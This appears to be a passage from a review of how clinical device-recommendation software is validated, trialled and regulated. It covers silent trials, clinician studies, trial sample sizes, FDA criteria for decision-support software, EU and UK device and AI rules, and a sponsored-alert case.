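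Most later articles take a position between these two. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) sets out a framework for repeated testing. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes external validation as a primary safety requirement where the stakes are high and calls for results by site as well as averages. *From bedside to bench* (2026) considers it essential for any tool that will be used outside the place where it was developed, and says it must be repeated as care changes. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) says that local testing and testing on data from a later period may be enough for a tool that one hospital builds for itself, but that testing across institutions matters when others will use it.

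Local testing alone is unlikely to be enough to validate a device recommender at a small clinic, because some devices are rarely prescribed. A clinic with 500 orthosis visits a year and New Zealand's prescribing habits would see about 60 heel cushions annually, so it could check that component in under two years. At the Korean rate, it would see a reverse gait plate only about every seven months. Hospitals like those in the sepsis studies have far more data, with 200,000 encounters to test on. A small clinic can catch obvious failures, such as a reversed angle or a product it doesn't stock, but has to rely on the developer's multi-clinic results for the rest.

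Software also scores higher in a local test against the clinic's own prescriptions if it copies the clinic's habits. Results from several clinics at least show where habits differ, which is a reason to ask which clinic is right. So developers should validate the software externally before they sell it, and each clinic should run a smaller local test before using it.

### Local recalibration, and when it becomes a different model

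If the model ranks patients well in a new clinic but its probabilities are inaccurate, the clinic can correct them with the calibration equation. The smallest change is to adjust only *α*, which raises or lowers every probability. Adjusting *β* as well makes the probabilities more or less extreme. Neither adjustment changes how the model ranks patients for a given component, as long as *β* is positive, so the AUROC from the external validation still applies. But the order of components on one patient's list can change, and so can which components pass the cutoff. The clinic should therefore check the corrected version on later patients, not on the ones it used for the correction.

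A model retrained on local records is a new model and needs its own internal validation. It may weigh heel angles or age differently, and the earlier AUROC was measured on the old model. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues were in effect testing four related models built with the same training procedure. Their results are stronger evidence about that procedure than about how a fifth hospital's version would perform.

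Recalibration also can't supply information that the model lacks. Van der Gun and colleagues decided against it for their stroke model. Some patients with low predicted scores recovered hardly at all (below 10 points), while others recovered well (above 35). Shifting the predictions upwards would have given all of these patients a middling predicted score, which few of them went on to get.

Recalibrating a device recommender matches it to local prescribing habits, which may or may not be right. If New Zealand differed from Korea only in how often podiatrists prescribe heel cushions, adjusting *α* would lower a 70% probability from the Korean model to about 15%. The lower figure is better advice if the podiatrists are right to use fewer cushions, but if they prescribe too few, the recalibrated software will recommend too few as well. Its measured accuracy will rise in either case.

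## Studies with clinicians before routine use

External validation uses decisions that clinicians have already made, so it can't show what clinicians do when they see a recommendation before deciding, or whether their patients benefit. Researchers usually study these questions in stages, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. Evans, Bryant and colleagues noted in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (2026) that evaluators may skip stages or run some in parallel. The table shows four stages for a device recommender.

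| Stage | Question | What researchers measure | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Does the software work on this clinic's live data? | Share of visits with usable output, AUROC, calibration | Missing or impossible output, or accuracy far below the external test |
| Simulated cases | Do clinicians prescribe better with it? | Quality of prescriptions with and without it, time taken, response to planted errors | No improvement, or clinicians accept the planted errors |
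| Small supervised use | Is it safe and workable in real appointments? | Overrides and reasons, errors, refits, usability | Errors that reach the patient, or clinicians who stop checking |
| Randomised comparison | Do patients do better? | Comfort, function, refitting, revision surgery | Harm, or no realistic chance of finding a worthwhile benefit |

Before each stage begins, a team should set numerical criteria for stopping, because it is hard to call a result bad after months of work.

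### Silent trials

In a silent trial of Jung and colleagues' foot orthosis model, the software would calculate its 15 probabilities when clinic staff enter the heel angles, and researchers would compare them with the actual prescriptions a few months later.

Testing the model on current patients can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. If staff enter the heel angles after the appointment, the record looks complete, but a live recommendation would come too late to use. The model also uses the sum and difference of the two heel angles, so someone has to decide what it should do for a patient with one foot. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, which is about brain scans, recommends planning in advance what happens to unusable scans and uncertain outputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress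 tests, such as images distorted by metal or anatomy unlike the training data.

A silent trial is usually too short to check rare components, like other tests at a single clinic. Its biggest advantage is that clinicians choose independently of the software. Once they see its output, agreement becomes partly circular. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Preoperative Planning and Patient-Specific Instrumentation*, tested AIJOINT on 42 knee replacements. Its plans matched the implanted size for 39 of 42 thigh-bone parts and 39 of 42 shin-bone parts, compared with 18 and 20 for two physicians who laid transparent templates over X-rays. But a surgeon and an engineer had made the AIJOINT plans together before the operations, whereas the physicians did their sizing afterwards, when it couldn't affect which implant was used. Some of AIJOINT's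 lead may come from surgeons implanting what they had planned.

Hospitals run silent trials of other kinds of software. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), in which radiologists could not see the software's output. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and to prepare its safety case, the written argument that it is safe to use.

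*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that silent trials get less attention than model development or formal clinical studies. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, from July 2026, reports that they have no formal guidance. A group called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

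Researchers also need a rule for what to do if the hidden output points to something the clinician has missed, such as a diabetic patient leaving without pressure relief. Telling the clinician protects the patient but means the trial is no longer silent for that visit.

*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial cannot show whether the software saves work or changes decisions. Clinicians have to see the output for a study to measure those effects.

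### Clinicians with and without the software

Simulated cases let clinicians use the software without risk to patients. Researchers give clinicians case files and ask them to write prescriptions with and without the software. Experts then judge the prescriptions without knowing which were written with it. Researchers can also plant wrong recommendations to see whether clinicians catch them, which directly tests for automation bias.

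*Effectiveness of a clinical decision support system for pointing device prescription* reports a study of OSCAR, the rule-based recommender for computer pointing devices, with 55 occupational therapists in two expert groups and two novice groups. One novice group used OSCAR, and its prescriptions were about as suitable as the experts' and significantly better than those of the novices who used the conventional method.

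The evidence that OSCAR helped novices is stronger than the evidence that they matched experts. If the groups were the same size, each had about 14 therapists. With groups that small, a study would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four, so the novices could still have been moderately worse than the experts.

It is also uncertain which part of OSCAR helped. The researchers credit its organised framework for clinical reasoning, and the novices who used it learned more about prescribing. A paper checklist with the same questions might have produced some of that benefit. A third group of novices using such a checklist would have separated the effect of the questions from the effect of the recommendations. Because people wrote OSCAR's rules, its success is little evidence of how well a model that gives no reasons would work.

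Evidence from diagnostic software also suggests that novices gain most. *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies of clinicians reading medical images with and without machine learning. Half of the 107 results tested for significance improved with the software. But in the six studies closest to normal practice, 16 of 20 results showed no difference. The typical study had four clinicians reading 123 cases each. Although that gives nearly 500 decisions, four people are too few to show how clinicians in general would respond.

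The software in that review dates from 2019 or earlier. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) counted 86 randomised trials, 70 of which reported positive primary results. That looks much better, but trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, and most of those counted concerned medical imaging rather than the choice of a treatment or device.

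Vasey and colleagues also found that clinicians don't reliably correct the software. Across 75 results, clinicians using the software scored higher than the software alone in 45 and lower in 25, so the software's performance alone can't predict how well a clinician will do with it. *Clinical Applicability of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Implant Planning and Surgical Guide Design* (Dawood, Elgarba and colleagues, 2026) compared automated dental implant plans with an expert's for 35 past cases. The software cut planning time by 41%, but in five cases it placed the tip of the implant outside the accepted distance from the expert's position. A useful next study would test whether dentists notice those five deviations.

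Studies showed improvements more often when clinicians decided before seeing the software's output than when they saw it from the start. Deciding first also leaves a record of how the software changed their decisions.

### First use with real patients, and DECIDE-AI

In a small supervised study, a few clinicians use the software in real appointments, and a senior colleague checks each prescription before anyone makes or fits the device. The researchers record every override and the reason for it, how long appointments take, and how many devices come back for adjustment.

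DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting such early studies. Vasey (2023), in *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*, describes how 151 experts from 18 countries took part in the process that led to its 27 items. It asks researchers to report:

- who the users were, what training they had, and whether they resemble the people who will eventually use the software
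- how users worked with the output and how it contributed to decisions
- how often users departed from the recommendations, and why
- errors, risks to patients, and any changes to the software during the study
- how easy the software was to use, tested by an established method, and how users improved with practice

For the insole software, this means that anyone reporting "90% acceptance" would also have to state whether the users were experienced orthotists or recent graduates, and whether acceptance rose because they learned to use the software or because they stopped checking it. Evans and colleagues found that DECIDE-AI was the only one of 32 frameworks to offer detail on testing usability. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and sets no pass mark, so a study could follow all 27 items and still show that the software is useless.

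Vasey's thesis illustrates why early studies need a simple comparison. He built a model to recommend prescriptions for patients with complications after surgery, but its top ten suggestions contained no more of the actual prescriptions than a fixed list of the most common ones. Similarly, a fixed list of insole components performed about as well as Jung and colleagues' model. A study with clinicians could give one group the fixed list to test whether the software adds anything.

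Five lower-limb prosthesis users and five clinicians took part in an early evaluation of ProsthetiX-AI, a prosthesis recommender that uses language models. The O&P EDGE reports that they rated it highly for accuracy and usability. Such ratings can show that people understand the screens and find the advice plausible, but measuring accuracy requires comparing the advice with something other than the raters' opinions. Five clinicians are also too few to find most problems. A flaw that would bother one clinician in ten has a 59% chance of bothering none of the five.

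If 50 patients use a recommended device and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 6%. Small studies can uncover frequent problems, but finding no harm in a small study doesn't prove that the software is safe.

A low override rate should also be interpreted with caution. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty*, from March 2026, reports that surgeons reviewed AIJOINT's plans for hip replacements and changed none of them, although they could still adjust during the operation. The plans may all have been good, or the surgeons may have accepted them because they looked reasonable. The study could have distinguished these explanations if the surgeons had drawn up their own plans for a sample of patients before seeing the software's.

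### Trials of AI implant planning

Most studies that follow patients after AI planning concern joint replacement, and few are randomised. *Reliable prediction of implant size and axial alignment* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2024), the study of 60 knees mentioned earlier, was not randomised. Surgeons planned 30 knees with AI from CT scans and 30 with X-ray templates. The AI plan matched the size of the thigh-bone implant in 27 of 30 patients, compared with 20 of 30 for templates, and the size of the shin-bone implant in 26, compared with 18.

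The AI group's advantage in function was small, about two points on WOMAC, a questionnaire about pain, stiffness and function on which lower scores are better. The AI group went from 60 before surgery to 11 a year later, and the template group went from 60 to 13. Differences between the patients who got each kind of planning could easily explain a gap that small. *Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning with patient-specific cutting guides*, from August 2026, reports a similar two-point gap at six months between two groups of 11, also without randomisation.

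Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of 3D Printing Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, randomised 60 patients to AI planning or to 3D-printed guides that show the surgeon where to cut. Operations were 8.5 minutes shorter with AI planning, but those patients had more pain the next day (6.2 against 5.4 out of 10). After three months, knee scores were almost the same (84.6 with AI and 85.8 with guides).

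The trial provides little evidence about the software because the groups also received implants from different manufacturers. In addition, the researchers excluded patients whose surgeon switched to conventional surgery during the operation. Surgeons were supposed to switch when a printed guide didn't fit the bone, so excluding these patients could have removed the guides' worst failures from the results.

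Taghavi, Salmani and colleagues (2026) combined the available hip studies in *Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty*. The odds of predicting the exact size were three to four times higher with AI planning than with X-ray templates, and operations were about 16 minutes shorter. But the average gain on the Harris Hip Score, which measures pain and function, was 0.73 points, far below the 16 to 18 or so that patients need for a meaningful improvement. All the AI studies took place in China, and only two were randomised.

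Seven of the AI studies in their tables report hip scores after surgery. In all six non-randomised studies, the AI group scored higher, by 0.3 to 7 points. In the only randomised one, which had 30 patients in each group, the AI group scored half a point lower. One trial that small can't settle whether AI improves scores, but we would expect this pattern if healthier patients or better surgeons tended to end up in the AI groups of the non-randomised studies.

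The other warning concerns CT scans. In most of these studies, the AI group had a CT scan and the comparison group had only X-rays, so the benefit may come from the scan. One study planned the same 59 hips in three ways:

| Planning method | Exact stem size | Exact cup size |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray templates | 29 of 59 | 24 of 59 |
| CT scan, planned without AI | 45 of 59 | 42 of 59 |
| CT scan, planned with AI | 42 of 59 | 44 of 59 |

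Here the scan accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but AI may still save staff hours of processing. In Li, Liu and colleagues' knee study, tracing the bones on a CT scan took about four minutes with software and more than two hours by hand.

A September 2026 editorial, *Enhancing gait therapy with artificial intelligence*, still lists the lack of high-quality randomised studies as an obstacle to AI hip planning. There is less evidence for orthoses and prostheses, and no randomised trial appears to have tested whether patients do better when software recommends their device.

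### What a good trial would need

RACER-Knee, a trial of a surgical robot rather than a device recommender, shows why patients' own results have to be the main outcome. HealthDay's *Robotic Arm Assisted TKR Offers Similar Outcome to Conventional TKR* (2026) reports that the trial randomised 339 patients of 33 surgeons at ten UK hospitals, 168 to robot-assisted knee replacement and 171 to conventional surgery. The main outcome was how aware patients were of their artificial knee during daily life. The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* reports that the robot was more precise, but that the groups were doing equally well a year later. The robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more.

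For an insole or a brace, suitable outcomes are comfort, walking ability, hours of wear, and whether the device had to be refitted or replaced. For an implant, they are pain, function and revision surgery. The choice has a large effect on the size of the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in an event rate from *p₁* to *p₂*, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

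patients. If software cut the share of braces that need refitting from 30% to 20%, the trial would need about 290 patients per group. If it cut revision surgery from 2% to 1.5%, the trial would need about 10,800 per group. These rates are invented, but they show why small trials measure function and leave revision to long follow-up. The RACER-Knee team will follow its patients for ten years.

#### Randomising clinics or patients

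Clinicians can learn from the software, as the OSCAR novices did, and then use what they learned on patients in the comparison group. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by assigning whole clinics to use the software or not. The cost is a larger trial, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. The number of patients has to increase by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinics. With 30 patients per clinic and *ρ* = 0.05, the factor is 2.45. The brace trial would grow from 580 patients to about 1,420, at 48 clinics. Recruiting more patients at each clinic helps only up to a point, since the trial would need at least 29 clinics however many patients each one had.

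Another problem is that the software and the clinician often choose the same device. If they differ for only one patient in five, the other four get the same device whichever group they are in. A fall in refitting from 30% to 20% among the patients whose device changes is then a fall from 30% to 28% overall, which takes about 16,000 patients to detect, before allowing for clustering.

One solution is to randomise only patients for whom the clinician and the software disagree. The clinician prescribes a device before seeing the software's recommendation, and if the two differ, the patient is randomly assigned one of them. With the same numbers, researchers would screen about 2,900 patients and follow 580. This is ethical only if the clinician considers both devices acceptable and the patient agrees. This design tests whether the recommended devices are better, but researchers would still need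 to find out whether clinicians follow the recommendations in practice.

#### Learning and blinding

Clinicians need practice cases before a trial starts recording results, or the results will partly reflect their inexperience. The software can also change during a study. In *Artificial Intelligence Templating for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Whitsell, Zackula and Bhargava, 2026), accuracy for the shin-bone part rose from 80% to 94% over the course of the study. A trial should therefore freeze the software version and treat both groups during the same period. Otherwise, researchers who compared last year's patients with this year's could credit the software with improvements that had other causes.

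Surgeons always know which method they are using, but patients and the people who assess them can be blinded, as they were in RACER-Knee. An insole trial could take the same measurements from every patient and provide similar-looking insoles, so that patients couldn't tell whether software had helped choose theirs. Blinding matters most for outcomes such as comfort, because patients who believe a computer designed their insole may rate it more highly.

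### Letting patients try the devices

A clinic can let a patient try several devices instead of predicting which one will suit them. *A patient-centered 'test-drive' strategy for ankle-foot orthosis prescription* (Shuman, Hendershot and colleagues, 2024) sets out a trial of this approach for people with leg injuries who already use an ankle brace.

An orthotist picks three braces for each participant. The participant first walks on a treadmill wearing a robotic device that imitates the stiffness of each brace in turn, and also tries the real braces in the laboratory. Participants then wear each real brace at home for two weeks, in random order and without knowing which is which. The main outcome is how much they like each brace on a 10-point scale. The researchers want to know whether a few minutes on the treadmill can predict which brace people prefer after two weeks. They plan to recruit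 56 people.

Each participant wears all three braces in turn, which gets around much of the problem that nobody can observe the same patient with two devices at once. Clinics could also use the results as a reference standard, scoring a brace recommender by how often it names the brace the patient liked best.

A robotic test-drive copies how a brace resists bending at the ankle, but not how it rubs or whether it fits in a shoe. Preference after two weeks may not predict falls or wear after a year. The protocol excludes people whose walking is limited by a neurological condition, so the study won't show whether test-drives work after a stroke. Its sample size calculation relies on pilot data from three people. Patients also can't test-drive implants. For braces, though, a recommender that does no better than a few minutes of test-driving on a treadmill would be hard to justify, provided the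 clinic can afford the robot.

### Do sizing aids need trials?

The argument for requiring trials is that better accuracy has repeatedly failed to improve results for patients. AI planning predicts hip implant sizes more accurately but makes almost no difference to function, and the knee robot is more precise but makes no difference to function. *AI as an intervention*, from January 2025, argues that developers should treat clinical AI as an intervention and judge it by patient outcomes. Because randomised trials are expensive, it recommends using silent trials and estimates from past records, like the weighting method described earlier, to decide which software should go to a randomised trial.

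The argument against requiring such studies is that many sizing aids don't claim to improve patients' results. They help a hospital decide which sizes to have ready, and the surgeon still tries temporary parts in the joint before choosing. Yapıcı argues that a prediction off by one size can still improve stock preparation and make planning more consistent. A trial large enough to detect a change in revision surgery would cost far more than such a tool could save.

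That argument is convincing for software that affects only which devices a hospital stocks, because a silent trial can measure the main risk. Oettl and colleagues' plan to order fewer hip cups relies on a model that predicted cup size to within 4 mm in 97.3% of cases, so the right cup would be missing from the set in about 27 of every 1,000 operations. A hospital can count those cases before it changes its orders, and it can keep a full set on site.

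The exemption shouldn't extend to software whose output determines what goes into the patient. If surgeons accept every plan unchanged, the software is choosing the implant, however it is labelled. Collamer lenses are an even clearer case, because the surgeon can't try several sizes in the eye first, and a bad fit can mean another operation. A trial of software that sizes these lenses could randomise only the eyes for which the software and the manufacturer's calculator choose different sizes and the surgeon considers both safe. It would also provide results for unusual sizes, which past records lack.

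## Which systems regulators review, and what they ask for

A developer can decide whether to run trials like these unless the law counts its software as a medical device. Which software counts varies by country. In the US, it can depend on whether a clinician types in a measurement or the software takes it from a photograph.

### The four US criteria

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the US, published draft guidance on the change in 2017 and 2019, a final version in 2022 and a replacement on 6 January 2026 (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). The agency reissued the current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), on 29 January with a small correction. The guidance describes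 how the agency reads the law and is not binding.

Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body (the image criterion).
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as facts about the patient, guidelines or published studies (the information criterion).
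- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition (the recommendation criterion).
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software (the review criterion).

A device recommender can meet all four criteria. One of the FDA's examples of non-device software lists drug, device, surgical and lifestyle options for patients with heart failure, based on the stage of the disease and clinical guidelines. That software still has to meet the review criterion.

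Under the recommendation criterion, the FDA accepts a ranked or unranked list of options, but not a specific treatment output or directive. A program that names a single product would not meet this criterion. The FDA therefore said in its 2026 guidance that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change this policy without an act of Congress.

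Software that advises patients directly cannot be excluded from regulation under the four criteria. A US company that ranked shoes for consumers, as FISICA does in South Korea, would have to rely on a separate exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software unrelated to treating a condition. The health secretary can bring excluded software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

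### Three recommenders

The table applies the criteria to three kinds of device recommender. The judgements are an interpretation of the guidance, and the FDA has not ruled on these examples.

| Criterion | Insole components ranked from heel angles a clinician typed in | Knee implant size computed from a CT scan | One brace suggested from the health record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Met | Not met | Met, unless the software reads sensor recordings |
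| Information | Probably met | Not met | Probably met |
| Recommendation | Met | Not met | Not met, but the FDA may be lenient |
| Review | Depends on what the maker discloses | Makes no difference | Depends on what the maker discloses |
| Likely status | Could be outside the definition | A device | Uncertain |

#### Insole components

Jung and colleagues' foot orthosis model uses heel angles that a clinician measures once. The FDA generally treats a single measurement as medical information and a series of measurements as a pattern, so software that uses typed-in angles should meet the image criterion. If the software instead calculated the angles from photographs of the patient's heels, it would be a device even if the angles were identical, because a photograph taken for a medical purpose is a medical image and measuring it counts as analysis.

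A maker could avoid this by splitting the product. The FDA generally accepts results from a legally marketed device as medical information, so if a separate, authorised camera system measured the angles and the clinician entered them, the recommender might be outside the definition again.

The ranked list meets the recommendation criterion more clearly than the version with strict cutoffs, which must often show one component or none. Clinicians usually prescribed several components, so it would be hard to argue that the one shown was the only appropriate option.

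The review criterion is the hardest to meet. The closest FDA example is a program that reads a patient's record, including the mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, far more than any orthosis model has had. The FDA still considers it a device because the developers did not adequately disclose the inputs. They also gave no details of how independent the validation data were from the development data, or how the cases were spread across sites and patient groups, and did not tell clinicians which variables had influenced a recommendation.

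Jung and colleagues have published their inputs and their validation method, but their software does not yet explain its output for an individual patient. If a US company sold it in its current form, the FDA would probably regulate it. In another FDA example, a program for chronic lung disease meets the review criterion partly by comparing the patient's daily steps with those of similar people in its database. An insole program could likewise show what clinicians had prescribed for past patients of a similar age with similar heel angles.

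#### Knee implant size

Software that computes a knee implant size from a CT scan is a device. The FDA gives a very similar example, a program that analyses images to build 3D models for planning orthopaedic surgery. That program fails the image, information and recommendation criteria for non-device software.

A program that predicts the size from height, weight and sex uses no image, so it could fall outside the definition if it showed the surgeon two or three likely sizes. Such programs predict the exact size much less often than those that read scans, so the less accurate software could reach surgeons without FDA review. The exemption makes some sense, because a surgeon can check a patient's height more easily than a computer's tracing of a bone, but it is not evidence that the software is accurate.

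#### One brace

The FDA might not enforce its device requirements for software that reads a stroke patient's record and suggests one ankle-foot orthosis. That depends on what "only one option is clinically appropriate" means, and the agency's examples support both a strict and a looser reading. A diagnostic program may give a single answer when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the FDA would also be lenient towards a program that recommends one specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors can often choose between several.

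Few brace recommenders would qualify under the strict test. In the "test-drive" trial described earlier, for example, an orthotist picks three plausible braces for every participant. Most recommenders might qualify under the looser test. The maker could avoid the question by giving a ranked list of two or three braces, which would also tell the clinician more. It could instead pad the list with braces nobody would choose, which might satisfy the wording without helping anyone.

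The FDA accepts a program that uses average daily steps, but it treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, even when they come from the patient's record. A brace recommender that read a step count would probably meet the image criterion, but one that read a sensor's stride-by-stride recording would not.

### What a clinician should be able to see

To meet the review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the inputs and how to obtain them, and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The validation part should cover:

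- the general method, such as machine learning or an expert panel
- the data, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the patients resemble their own and whether the development and validation sets were independent
- the results of clinical validation studies, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely

The output should also point out any missing or unexpected patient values. These are recommendations, so a maker can take another approach if clinicians can still review the basis for the output. The FDA does not think clinicians can do this when a decision is urgent, partly because automation bias increases under time pressure.

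For Jung and colleagues' software, a good label would state that the records came from one hospital, that most of the visits were by children, and that nobody has published a test at another clinic. It would also state that the strict cutoffs miss more for children than for adults, and that the developers had very few examples of reverse gait plates to train on. An orthotist who mostly treats adults could use this information.

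Other figures are much harder to judge. A label could truthfully state that the model's top three recommendations nearly always include a prescribed component, but few readers would suspect that a fixed list might do as well. The FDA's list of disclosures does not include a comparison with such a simple rule. Sensitivity also fell by more than half between the preprint and the published article, and a label reporting either number would have looked complete.

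The objection to the review criterion is that few clinicians could do this kind of checking, and those who could would not have time during an appointment. In its examples of acceptable software, the FDA assumes a professional with "sufficient time and training" to assess the underlying evidence. The survey by Galbert and Buis suggests that many prescribers do not have that time.

The objection is a strong argument that disclosure can't replace testing by someone qualified, but a weaker argument against disclosure itself. One person can read the validation data for a whole clinic, and outside researchers can find mistakes in it. The clinician at the appointment then has the easier task of judging whether the recommendation makes sense for the patient's foot.

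Clinicians may also be blamed for flaws they had no real chance of spotting. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. She was commenting on British proposals, but a US rule that exempts software because a clinician can check it creates the same risk.

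Regulated software does not necessarily come with better information for clinicians. Most makers of moderate-risk devices in the US show the FDA that a new product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, which seldom requires a trial showing that patients do better. When the FDA had cleared close to 900 AI devices, Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, reported that adoption was slow because healthcare organisations had limited information to base purchases on. Participants in its discussions wanted the FDA process to give them more test data.

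### The European Union

EU law does not exempt software on the grounds that a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Gleiss Lutz (2026), a German law firm, notes that the rule leaves almost no device software in class I.

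On this reading, the ranked list of insole components would be class IIa. Software that sizes knee implants or collamer lenses would be at least class IIb, because a wrong size can lead to another operation. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product before sale, including the maker's quality system and clinical evidence. The ranked list would therefore need an outside assessment in the EU, even though it might not be regulated in the US.

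On 16 December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed simplifying the device rules, with a new version of Rule 11. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the Commission wants to match classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. Lawyers differ on how much the proposal would change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all device software will remain in class IIa or above, while Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK medical devices regulations* says the proposal would lower the class of some software. Both could be right if most of the reductions are from IIb to IIa.

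COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, an industry position paper, also objects to the wording, describing terms such as "inform" and "drive" as too open to interpretation. A ranked list of components would presumably inform a decision, and a single implant size might drive one. The FDA has struggled with a similar distinction. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and the existing Rule 11 applies until an amendment takes effect.

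#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. AI software that is a medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessment. In practice, nearly every machine-learning system that recommends devices meets this condition.

These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The 2 December 2027 date that also appears in summaries of the change is for standalone systems in areas such as recruitment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

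The duties that will apply in 2028 are still unsettled. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit requirements that device law already covers with equal or better protection, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for those decisions. The December 2025 proposal would go further by making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

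Two other changes affect clinics sooner. The amended Act extends the rules on real-world testing to AI in regulated products, which could make it easier to run small supervised studies before a product goes on sale. Organisations that use AI must also help their staff understand it, although they no longer have to ensure a particular level of understanding. This requirement slightly weakens the objection that clinicians can't interpret validation data.

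### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose (Northern Ireland follows EU device rules). The UK government's *Medical devices regulations* lists medical decision support software as an example of a device. But software is often in class I, which also includes standard adhesive bandages. The UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains that makers of class I devices declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements.

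The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the UK regulator set up in 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's finding that makers have classified many AI products as class I themselves, leaving a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. The Commission suggested that some of these products may need more oversight before use. In its earlier call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, and 61% considered the clinical evidence requirements insufficient. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the percentages don't measure opinion across the health service.

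The Commission also proposed staged authorisation, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). New AI models would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once they had shown real-world safety and performance. For a device recommender, this would add something like a small supervised study to the approval process. These are only recommendations for now, and the government has promised a formal response.

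The MHRA published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 on 8 May (Hill, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* describes them as closely aligned with current EU rules. Software is an exception. According to Latham & Watkins, most of it would stay in class I, whereas the EU would put it in class IIa. If the draft became law in that form, the Commission's concern about self-declared products would remain.

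In October 2026, the government also announced that it would accept devices with the EU's CE mark indefinitely. Law (2026), in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*, reports that this shelves plans to require a separate British mark by 2030. The change still needs legislation, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). Two similar insole recommenders could therefore be on sale in Britain, one assessed by a notified body for the EU market and the other only by its maker. A clinic should ask which kind it is buying and whether the maker has accepted the reporting duties that come with regulated status.

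### When the software's maker also sells the device

The FDA's recommended disclosures do not include who paid for the software or whose products it can recommend. This information matters because manufacturers can pay to influence clinical software, as an opioid manufacturer did with Practice Fusion, a company that supplied electronic health records to doctors' practices. The manufacturer paid nearly $1 million in exchange for an alert that prompted doctors to assess patients' pain and then offered treatment options, including opioids. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

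Practice Fusion had pitched the alert to the manufacturer as a way to increase prescriptions. Prosecutors also alleged kickbacks for 13 other alerts, and said drug companies chose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for showing them and sometimes drafted the text. Doctors had no obvious way to tell that a sponsor had shaped the list of options they saw.

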